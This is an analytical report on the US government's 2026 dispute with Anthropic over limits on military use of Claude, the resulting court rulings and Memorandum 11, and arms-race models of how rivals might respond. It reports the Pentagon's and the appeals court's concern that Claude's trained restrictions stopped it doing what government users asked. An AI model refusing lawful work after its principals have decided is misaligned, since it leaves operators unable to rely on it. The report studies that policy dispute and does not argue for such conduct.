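# How one state's pressure on its AI companies affects rivals' limits on military AI

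## What pressure has Washington put on AI companies, and which limits are at stake?

Governments limit how their own armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) through law, directives and military doctrine. AI companies also set limits for their customers, including the military, through contracts, usage policies and the way they train their models. In 2026 the US government penalised Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, because it would not let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

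Much of the argument about that decision has been over domestic questions, such as who governs, who may refuse a customer, and what a procurement law allows. But other governments, including China's, have their own limits on military AI, and they watch Washington. If they take the treatment of Anthropic as a sign that the United States is giving up restraint, they may decide that keeping their own limits is too risky. How plausible this is depends first on what Washington did, which is more complicated than it looks from abroad.

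### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic says Claude became the department's most widely used frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems available), used for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. According to press reports, US forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic asked how the military was using its model, and officials took the question as a hint that the company might object to some uses and try to block them. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic and other AI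 companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

If a company accepts the lawful-use demand, only the law and the government's own policy limit what the military does with its model. Anthropic offered to adapt its usage policy but would not allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In the last week of February 2026, after months of talks had failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday the 27th to accept the demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined.

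On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it, and stop using its products within six months. The designation followed in March. This legal label shuts a vendor out of defence work, and the Pentagon more typically applies it to companies it suspects of ties to adversary governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars.

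OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of the ban. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the contract included human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI had accepted the lawful-use formula. Its published wording barred its models from independently directing an autonomous weapon only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. This promise is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because it will change whenever the government changes its own limit. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* on its later AI memorandum lists among the president's achievements. Anthropic could not be one of the eight because the designation was in force.

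Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. A federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under review there. In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. As Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company.

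For a few days in early September, the administration seemed divided over Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and described the company as back on the right side. A day later, Pentagon official Emil Michael posted that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk for the department and the defence industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

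On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law at issue, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, plant an unwanted function in it, or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. The definition doesn't require a foreign connection. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a recent dispute over whether the contract permitted Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. Lin had viewed the same events as retaliation, but the majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because it concluded that the department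 had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade association's response a week after the ruling, treats it as a source of uncertainty for every contractor because it widens what can count as a supply-chain risk. That reading seems fair, since the court found the statute broad enough to cover both saboteurs and vendors that openly state what their products will refuse to do, though the two are quite different. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court. No further ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban still stands.

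### Who should decide what a model may do in war

The Pentagon's case is primarily about who has the authority to decide how the military uses AI. Military power in a democracy answers to voters, and the White House describes a chain of accountability that "runs from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". In this argument, a software vendor has no place in that chain. If a company forbids a use that Congress and the president have made lawful, it puts its own judgement above theirs on matters where it lacks the facts and bears none of the blame. Trump and Hegseth put this more harshly, accusing Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

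The appeals court was also persuaded by a practical concern, that a commander who relies on a model needs to know in advance what it will do. The majority took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. Some of Anthropic's restrictions lie in the model's training, where the company tries to instil principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Such principles are hard to list exhaustively in a contract, and nobody can say for certain how a model trained on them will behave in a situation its makers did not foresee. Changing a model's trained behaviour also takes longer than waiving a contract clause.

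Anthropic gives different reasons for its two refusals. Its objection to autonomous weapons is technical. Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". That objection would lapse once the systems improved. Anthropic opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, a problem that better technology would make worse.

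On weapons, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about a future use. According to the Congressional Research Service, there was no public evidence in April that the Pentagon ran Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Both sides wanted the principle settled before the need arose. The Pentagon could have dropped Anthropic by letting the contract lapse and buying from a competitor. Designating the company did more, because the designation also reaches subcontractors who would use Claude on Pentagon work, and every other AI company could see the consequences of the same refusal. The D.C. Circuit said the department had ample support for finding a risk in Claude's continued presence anywhere in its systems. That may be right as a matter of procurement law, but the designation is still a penalty.

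The Pentagon's argument is weak where it relies on the word "lawful", because Congress has passed no law on how the department may use AI models or how reliable they must be. The main constraint on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department wrote and can rewrite. An appeal to democratic authority is strongest where the legislature has passed laws, and here it mostly has not. Anthropic's position has a weakness too, because nobody elected Amodei, and the company can drop limits that it set on its own judgement.

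### Memorandum 11

Three months after the designation, Trump made the Pentagon's position against one company into policy for all of them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It rescinds and replaces President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, summarises Biden's memorandum as an effort to lead in safe AI development, use AI for national security and promote international governance. Trump's White House calls Biden's memorandum outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates".

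Section 2(c) contains the rule that matters most to vendors. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system on which American forces depend. The rule groups suppliers with adversaries, which is significant after the Anthropic affair. Its most obvious targets are remote off-switches and unannounced updates that change how a model behaves in the field, and few people would want a company to be able to use either on an army in combat.

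The rule's reach beyond that is less clear. On a narrow reading, a company would satisfy section 2(c) by handing over a fixed copy of its model and giving up all power to alter it, even if the contract forbade certain uses. That contract would still fail the lawful-use demand. On a broad reading, a refusal trained into the model before delivery also "prevents use", so the rule covers the model's design as well as the vendor's access to it. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about Claude is closer to the broad reading, although the court was applying a different law.

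Section 3(b) of the memorandum requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This also applies to companies that work as subcontractors. An agency may grant a waiver for up to a year if it needs the company, but its head must report each waiver to the White House within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), told clients to expect the memorandum's broad principles to become contract requirements. If they do, the next company to refuse the government's terms will face an established procedure rather than an improvised ultimatum.

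The memorandum's accountability section rules out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, censorship and the embedding of ideological bias, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls these assurances "lip service". On both readings, however, the bar on surveillance extends only as far as existing law does. Anthropic's refusal mattered because surveillance can be lawful even on a mass scale.

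The memorandum's preamble also justifies faster adoption by pointing to foreign competitors who use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A later section directs the intelligence agencies to make foreign AI technology and policy a priority.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue revision

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive is the closest thing the United States has to a government limit on autonomous weapons, though it allows more than people often assume.

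The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People often call this "out of the loop". In a human-supervised system ("on the loop"), an operator can watch and halt an engagement, and in a semi-autonomous one ("in the loop"), the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive bans none of these, but it requires every weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people who command and operate it. It also requires autonomous systems to go through an approval process before the military develops or fields them, and includes a flow chart for determining whether a weapon needs senior review.

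"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is a looser standard than human control, if human control means that a person makes or can stop each decision to use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgment can come earlier, when a person assesses the setting and decides to deploy the weapon in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon may then operate by itself. Anthropic's limit on weapons was therefore stricter than the government's own rule, because it excluded a class of weapon that the directive allows subject to review.

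It is hard to judge how strict the review has been in practice, because the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The argument over the revision has been mostly about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing terms because people in the debate cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The think tank CSIS wants a broader change. Its *Defining Autonomy* treats the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as part of the weapon system, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. That change would matter a good deal for a company like Anthropic, whose models are far more likely to be used in the targeting software than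 in the drone.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to the pace. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly-fire deaths. He warned that the United States could lose its access to foreign bases and airspace after an accident with a hastily fielded system, and that adversaries might try to cause such an accident.

The 90 days ended on about 3 September. By early December no new version had appeared in public, so the 2023 text remains the published one. A revision could exist in secret, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, but a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons. The new version may well keep the phrase about human judgement, but it could still loosen the directive by changing the definitions,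 the list of exempt weapons or the rules on who must approve what.

### Which limits moved

Company limits and state limits have fared differently, but they are easy to confuse because news coverage calls both "guardrails".

Anthropic has not publicly changed its two refusals, and said after the September ruling that it remained confident in its position. But the refusals have lost most of their practical effect on the military, because limits on Claude don't affect anyone barred from using it. The larger change is in what other companies can expect to negotiate. OpenAI's contract ties its limit on weapons to Pentagon policy, and Memorandum 11 directs agencies to use contracts that don't let vendors disable or alter a model. Company limits are now a much weaker separate check on the American military than they were in January 2026.

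The picture is more mixed for limits set by the state. The 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance" are no longer in force. Alongside the memorandum, the Biden White House had issued a framework that listed prohibited uses of AI, including removing the human from the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The "associated guidance" appears to include this framework. If it does, a written prohibition has lapsed, though that does not prove that anyone intends to do what it forbade. Doctrine may be changing too. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) ("Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars") relays a Bloomberg account of internal documents, according to which AI would have a larger role under an updated US targeting doctrine. This report is second-hand, and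 AI could have a larger role in picking targets while a human still decides whether to strike.

The Pentagon is meanwhile building an organisation that will want large numbers of autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The new combatant command requires legislation from Congress. Creating it doesn't relax any rule, but it does create a powerful group inside the department that favours reading the rules generously.

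Some senators, by contrast, are trying to write limits on military AI into law, with little result so far. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a statutory ban on three military uses of AI. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) lists the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons first. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, which NOTUS described in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons, conducting domestic surveillance of Americans and, in most cases, operating fully autonomous weapons. The last two are uses Anthropic has refused to allow. If the bill passed, the company's limits would become law, and the Pentagon's complaint about unelected vendors would no longer apply.

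A milder version has advanced further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill, the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would add no new restriction, but the Pentagon could no longer drop the existing one on its own. The House draft did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted stronger oversight. In late October, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) still described Congress as considering safeguards.

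The companies' limit on autonomous weapons has visibly loosened. The state's own rule is subject to an order to change it, but no change has been made public yet, and one committee has voted to make the rule harder to change.

### The claim in four links

For pressure on American companies to loosen a rival's limits, the rival government must see the pressure, read it as a loss of American restraint, have a reason to respond, and relax a limit it would otherwise have kept. Each step depends on the earlier ones, and the whole sequence can be unlikely even if every step sounds plausible. For illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of happening given that the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be about 24%.

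Rivals can easily see some of Washington's pressure on AI companies. Trump announced the ban in public, the lawsuits led to a published opinion, and the memorandum is on the White House website. Rivals would learn more from the contracts with the other companies, the classified annex and the Pentagon's reviews of particular weapons, but these are far harder to observe.

The second link concerns signals, which are acts from which others draw conclusions about what a government intends or is prepared to do. What Washington's treatment of Anthropic signals is open to dispute. A foreign analyst could conclude that the United States wants autonomous weapons without human control and has removed an obstacle. The same analyst could see a quarrel over who is in charge, in which the government asserted authority over a supplier and left its own rule on weapons unchanged. Company limits are distinct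 from state limits, so a rival that draws conclusions about state limits from this case has to infer something about the government's future conduct from its treatment of a firm.

The usual explanation for the third link is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, so the rival responds in kind even if neither wants a fight. If each side keeps building up weapons in answer to the other, the result is an arms race. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on autonomous weapons reports similar reasoning among some senior American leaders, who think the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. But a rival could instead invest in defences, try to steal the models, or do nothing because it had already assumed that American restraint was weak.

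The fourth link is the most demanding. It requires the rival to have a limit that constrains it and to drop that limit because of the American pressure. Evidence that China had loosened a rule after February 2026 would not be enough, since it might have done so anyway. It would also be hard to separate the effect of the pressure on Anthropic from that of the year's other events, including the new memorandum, the new command and the targeting doctrine. A planner in Beijing who did react would probably be reacting to all of these together, and the treatment of one company may be a small part of the reason.

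"Restricting" AI companies can also mean holding them back from military work. A government might forbid its companies to supply certain systems, or leave in place the refusals that companies choose for themselves. If American companies had kept refusing with Washington's approval, would rivals have copied the restraint or taken advantage of it? The Pentagon fears they would have taken advantage, and that fear deserves the same scrutiny as the fear that rivals will imitate a loosening. Rivals may not respond to restraint and loosening in the same way. A government that dismisses a rival's restraint as talk may still respond when it ends, because a fielded weapon is easier to verify than restraint.

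## What do arms-race models predict when one side drops a limit?

If Washington drops a limit on military AI, a rival has a strategic reason to follow only if its own best choice depends on what it expects Washington to do. How much a state gains from being the only one without the limit can determine whether the rival's choice depends on Washington's.

### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose the United States and a rival each have to decide, once and without knowing the other's decision, whether to keep a limit such as human control over every strike. Game theorists describe such a situation by giving each outcome a payoff, a number that is higher the more a state prefers the outcome. Here each state gets 4 if both keep the limit. If both drop it, each gets 2, because both now face faster and less predictable weapons and neither has gained an advantage. A state that keeps its limit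 while the other drops it gets 0. The payoff for dropping the limit alone is 5 in the game that theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, and 3 in the one they call the stag hunt. The rival's payoffs are then:

| Rival's choice | US keeps its limit | US drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 4 | 0 |
| Drop it (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |
| Drop it (stag hunt) | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival does better by dropping its limit whether the United States restrains itself (5 instead of 4) or not (2 instead of 0). The United States has the same incentive, so both drop their limits and get 2 each, less than the 4 each would get by keeping them.

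The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them could run off and catch a hare. A rival that is sure of American restraint keeps its limit, because keeping it is worth 4 and dropping it is worth 3. If the rival is unsure, its choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to American restraint. Keeping the limit is worth 4p on average, and dropping it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Keeping it is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3.

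Washington's pressure on its AI companies can affect this calculation by lowering p. In the prisoner's dilemma, this doesn't change the rival's choice, which doesn't depend on p. In the stag hunt, it changes the choice only if p falls below the threshold. A rival whose estimate falls from 90% to 75% keeps its limit, one whose estimate falls from 75% to 60% drops it, and one whose estimate falls from 40% to 10% had already dropped it. Whether an event changes a rival's decision therefore depends on how close p was to the threshold as well as on how dramatic the event is. How much, if at all, the treatment of one company should change p depends on how governments interpret each other's signals.

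The two main worries about military AI assume different games. People who fear that the pressure on Anthropic will loosen China's limits are assuming something like a stag hunt, in which China would have held back if it had trusted the United States to do the same. The Pentagon's fear that rivals would exploit American restraint fits the prisoner's dilemma better. Both worries can be right about different limits, but they are hard to reconcile for a single decision about one limit. If China would drop the limit whatever it expected the United States to do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, American pressure isn't the reason it does.

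Pressure could also change the payoffs. If American weapons became much more effective without their limits, the payoff for a rival that kept its own limits might fall below 0. A payoff of −2 would raise the stag-hunt threshold from 67% to 80%. The rival would then be reacting to weapons that the pressure helped to produce, and would do so even if it drew no conclusion from the quarrel with Anthropic.

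States also face each other more than once, so restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side keeps its limit as long as the other does and abandons it for good after a breach. A state that drops its limit first gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 every time. With these payoffs, restraint can last if each state values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. An American breach would then lead the rival to drop its limit too, provided the rival could see the breach. The claim that beliefs matter only in the stag hunt is therefore less clearly true of a long rivalry than of a single decision.

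### How a cut in restraint spreads

Both games treat a limit as something a state either has or doesn't have. In practice governments loosen limits by degrees, as the Pentagon could do in revising Directive 3000.09. The oldest mathematical account of arms races handles degrees well. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist whose *Arms and Insecurity* appeared after his death in 1960, described two rivals' stocks of arms, x and y, with a pair of equations:

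dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are how fast each state's stock of arms grows. Each state adds arms in response to the other's (k and l) and slows down as its own stock becomes a burden (a and b). The constants g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The first state stops adding arms when dx/dt = 0, which gives x = (k/a)y + g/a. This line is its reaction curve, and the slope k/a is how much the first state's stock changes along it for each unit of change in its rival's.

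The same form can describe restraint. State A's restraint is then a constant, set by its own politics and law, plus a slope multiplied by the restraint it sees in state B. B's restraint follows the same rule. Pressure on AI companies lowers A's constant. Suppose it falls by 1 and both slopes are 0.5. B responds by cutting its restraint by 0.5, A then cuts a further 0.25, B another 0.125, and so on. A's cuts add up to 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, and B's to half of that, 0.67. A ends up less restrained than it intended because B's cuts lead it to make further cuts of its own.

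The outcome depends mostly on B's slope. If it is 0, B's restraint doesn't change and A's falls by 1. If B's slope is −0.5 while A's stays at 0.5, B becomes more restrained by 0.4, which leads A to restore some of its own restraint, for a net fall of 0.8. Steep positive slopes are much more dangerous. If both slopes are 0.9, the same initial cut lowers A's restraint by about 5.3 and B's by about 4.7. If the product of the slopes exceeds 1, the cuts grow with every round until no limits remain. These numbers are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary.

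For military AI, a positive slope means that a rival's commanders expect human control to become a handicap. If PLA officers think they will face American drones that pick targets without human approval, they may conclude that requiring approval for their own drones would lose them the engagement. That reasoning is most persuasive where seconds count, as in missile defence or combat between drone swarms, and much less so in planning a campaign over several days.

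A slope of 0 can mean that the rival has a firm limit, based on its own politics or its distrust of the technology, or that its limit is already so loose that there is nothing left to relax. The slope is also 0 in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the rival drops its limit whatever the other side does. So if China's conduct had not changed since February 2026, that alone wouldn't show whether its limits were strong or worthless. The slope is probably also 0 for mass domestic surveillance, the other use Anthropic refused. American surveillance of Americans does not threaten China's army, so in an arms-race model Beijing has no reason to respond to it.

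If the slope is negative, B tightens its limits as A loosens. A government might do that because it fears that rushed autonomous weapons on both sides could start a war by accident, or because it wants credit abroad as the more responsible power. But if the response is linear, a rival that tightens when Washington loosens would also loosen when Washington tightens, which is the exploitation that the Pentagon worries about.

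A single slope for a whole country would hide differences between weapons, since a government might match its rival on drones and ignore it on nuclear command. Richardson thought of his equations as describing what people would do if they didn't stop to think. The equations also assume that a state reacts as strongly when a rival tightens its limits as when it loosens them. Later statistical work doesn't settle how one state's rules affect another's, because it examines the effect of arms on war. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that early studies found that rapid arming went together with war, and that later ones found this only for some types of arms race.

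*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows why the slope may be hard to predict even in theory. In its model, competing labs choose how much computing power to put into making their AI more capable, given that a catastrophe at one lab would ruin all of them. In the calibrated version, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down part of the way, so the reaction curve has a slope between 0 and 1. But the response depends on how the labs divide the commercial prize, and under some divisions one lab's restraint does not encourage restraint in the others. The sign of the slope is even more uncertain for governments, whose goals are less well known than those of the three labs in the model.

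### Races with a finish line

In Richardson's arms-race model, states have no goal they could reach. Models of AI races include a prize, and the danger comes from what competitors give up to win it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster, and everyone gets 0. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

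In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The other team can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to that team. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The other team stops trying to win when losing is worth at least as much, which happens when s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e, so the risk of disaster is highest when the lead is small and enmity is high. With maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance.

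Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. Teams that know a rival is close in capability cut precautions to stay ahead of it. At lower levels of enmity, though, knowing the other side's capability can be safer than guessing it.

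Suppose a state's pressure on its AI companies gave its armed forces more capable AI. In the model, if that state was behind, it would close the gap and the leader would cut safety to stay ahead. If it was already ahead, its lead would widen, so it could maintain more safety and the laggard would have less reason to take risks. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that one side's push for military AI makes the other side reckless. However, the push could also raise enmity (e). With a lead of 0.4, an increase in e from 0.5 to 1 lowers the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.4, even with no change in either side's technology.

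These results depend heavily on the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed it in a model of two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. The states choose safety as before, and a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety. But luck now plays a part, and the probability that state i beats state j is

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

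where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52% chance of winning, hardly better than a coin toss. The same lead gives 73% at m = 10 and over 99% at m = 50. Each state's expected payoff is its own safety times its chance of winning, plus the rival's safety times the rival's chance of winning, with the second part reduced by enmity.

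Emery-Xu and colleagues' main result is that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it gives up. Decisiveness, measured by m, also changes the effect of information. In their example with high enmity, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Public knowledge reduces danger when a state learns it is far behind and competes less, but increases it when two states learn they are level. The first effect is larger in races that luck can decide, and the second is larger in decisive races.

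Two extensions of the model are relevant to military limits. In the basic version, only the winner uses the technology, so only the winner's precautions matter. The first extension lets the loser's carelessness cause the disaster too, which is closer to military AI because several countries will field it at the same time. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each receives only part of the benefit of its own care. The second extension lets states differ in how bad a disaster would be for them. A state that cares about disasters then takes fewer precautions when racing a rival that cares little than when racing one like itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies are the more careful type, though the mathematics applies to any such difference.

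These predictions depend on m, which the model takes as fixed and known to both sides. Nobody has measured m for military AI, and much of the disagreement about arms races may be about m and the size of the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that states building the next fighter jet or tank are unlikely to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because they lose little by coming second. If autonomous drones are similar, improving every year but never deciding a war by themselves, rivals should feel only modest pressure to match an American loosening of limits. The pressure would be much stronger if governments believed that military AI was about to give one of them lasting dominance. A change in that belief would probably affect a rival's limits more than the treatment of any single company would.

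The gap between the competitors also matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when a state that is behind would use a risky technology before anyone had learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state holds off unless it catches up with the leader. In related work that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. Predicting China's response therefore requires a view on who is ahead, by how much, and how bad each side thinks it would be to lose.

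The race models fit some limits better than others. They assume a disaster that hurts everyone equally, but an autonomous weapon that fires on the wrong target mostly harms the people near it and the army that launched it. Senator Gallego's warning about friendly fire concerned this kind of harm. A state that is harmed by its own errors has a reason to keep human control whatever its rival does, so it responds less to its rival's choices than the race models suggest.

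### When restraint serves a state's own interest

In several more recent models, a selfish state would sometimes choose restraint. This result comes from a different assumption about the payoffs, usually that the shared disaster is worse than defeat.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically important area. Two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, their uncertainty about whether the technology is possible, and the harm from losing control of it. Armstrong and colleagues limited enmity so that a rival's victory could be as bad as a disaster, but no disaster could be much worse than defeat. Roussel and colleagues let the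 harm from catastrophe far exceed the value of winning, which leads to four situations.

If catastrophe seems minor compared with losing the race, both states race whatever the other does. This case, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, is most likely when the states are nearly level. If catastrophe seems bad enough, both pause whatever the other does. In between is a stag hunt, in which each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. This is the only case in which beliefs about the other side's intentions change the outcome. In a fourth case, the front-runner pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it. The Pentagon fears something close to this, with the United States as the cautious front-runner.

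The model is about superintelligence, so its conclusion does not necessarily apply to drones. It best fits the limit on AI in nuclear launch, where a machine's error could destroy both countries and neither gains much by removing the human. A state has good reason to keep that limit even if its rival has dropped it. With drones, the shared danger is small and the advantage in battle may be large, so states are more tempted to drop human control. Rivals should therefore be least likely to drop the nuclear limit in response to Washington's actions, and more likely to drop limits on battlefield targeting.

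Other models change the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' race model a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to causes the losers also value to some degree. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. If the winner gives away half, and a competitor finds the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by 37.5%. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. Firms are often better off signing, and the benefit is largest when the race is most dangerous. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain between states in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both states prefer to honour the bargain even without enforcement.

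Military superiority is harder to share than profits or civilian technology, so these bargains may have no close equivalent for autonomous weapons. They do show that the prisoner's dilemma depends on payoffs, which governments can sometimes change. Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that face a common danger. In that work, a low risk of disaster sustains endless racing and a high risk rules it out. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back, which suggests why verification matters so much to any agreement between states.

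### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines whether people respond to a rival's recklessness as these models assume. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize.

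Players who won or tied could still lose their earnings to a setback, and the more often they had chosen the unsafe option, the more likely this was. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, unlike the shared disasters in the formal models.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a separate measure of each person's appetite for risk to predict unsafe choices. Instead, unsafe choices were about equally frequent at the two risk levels, and risk appetite had no significant effect.

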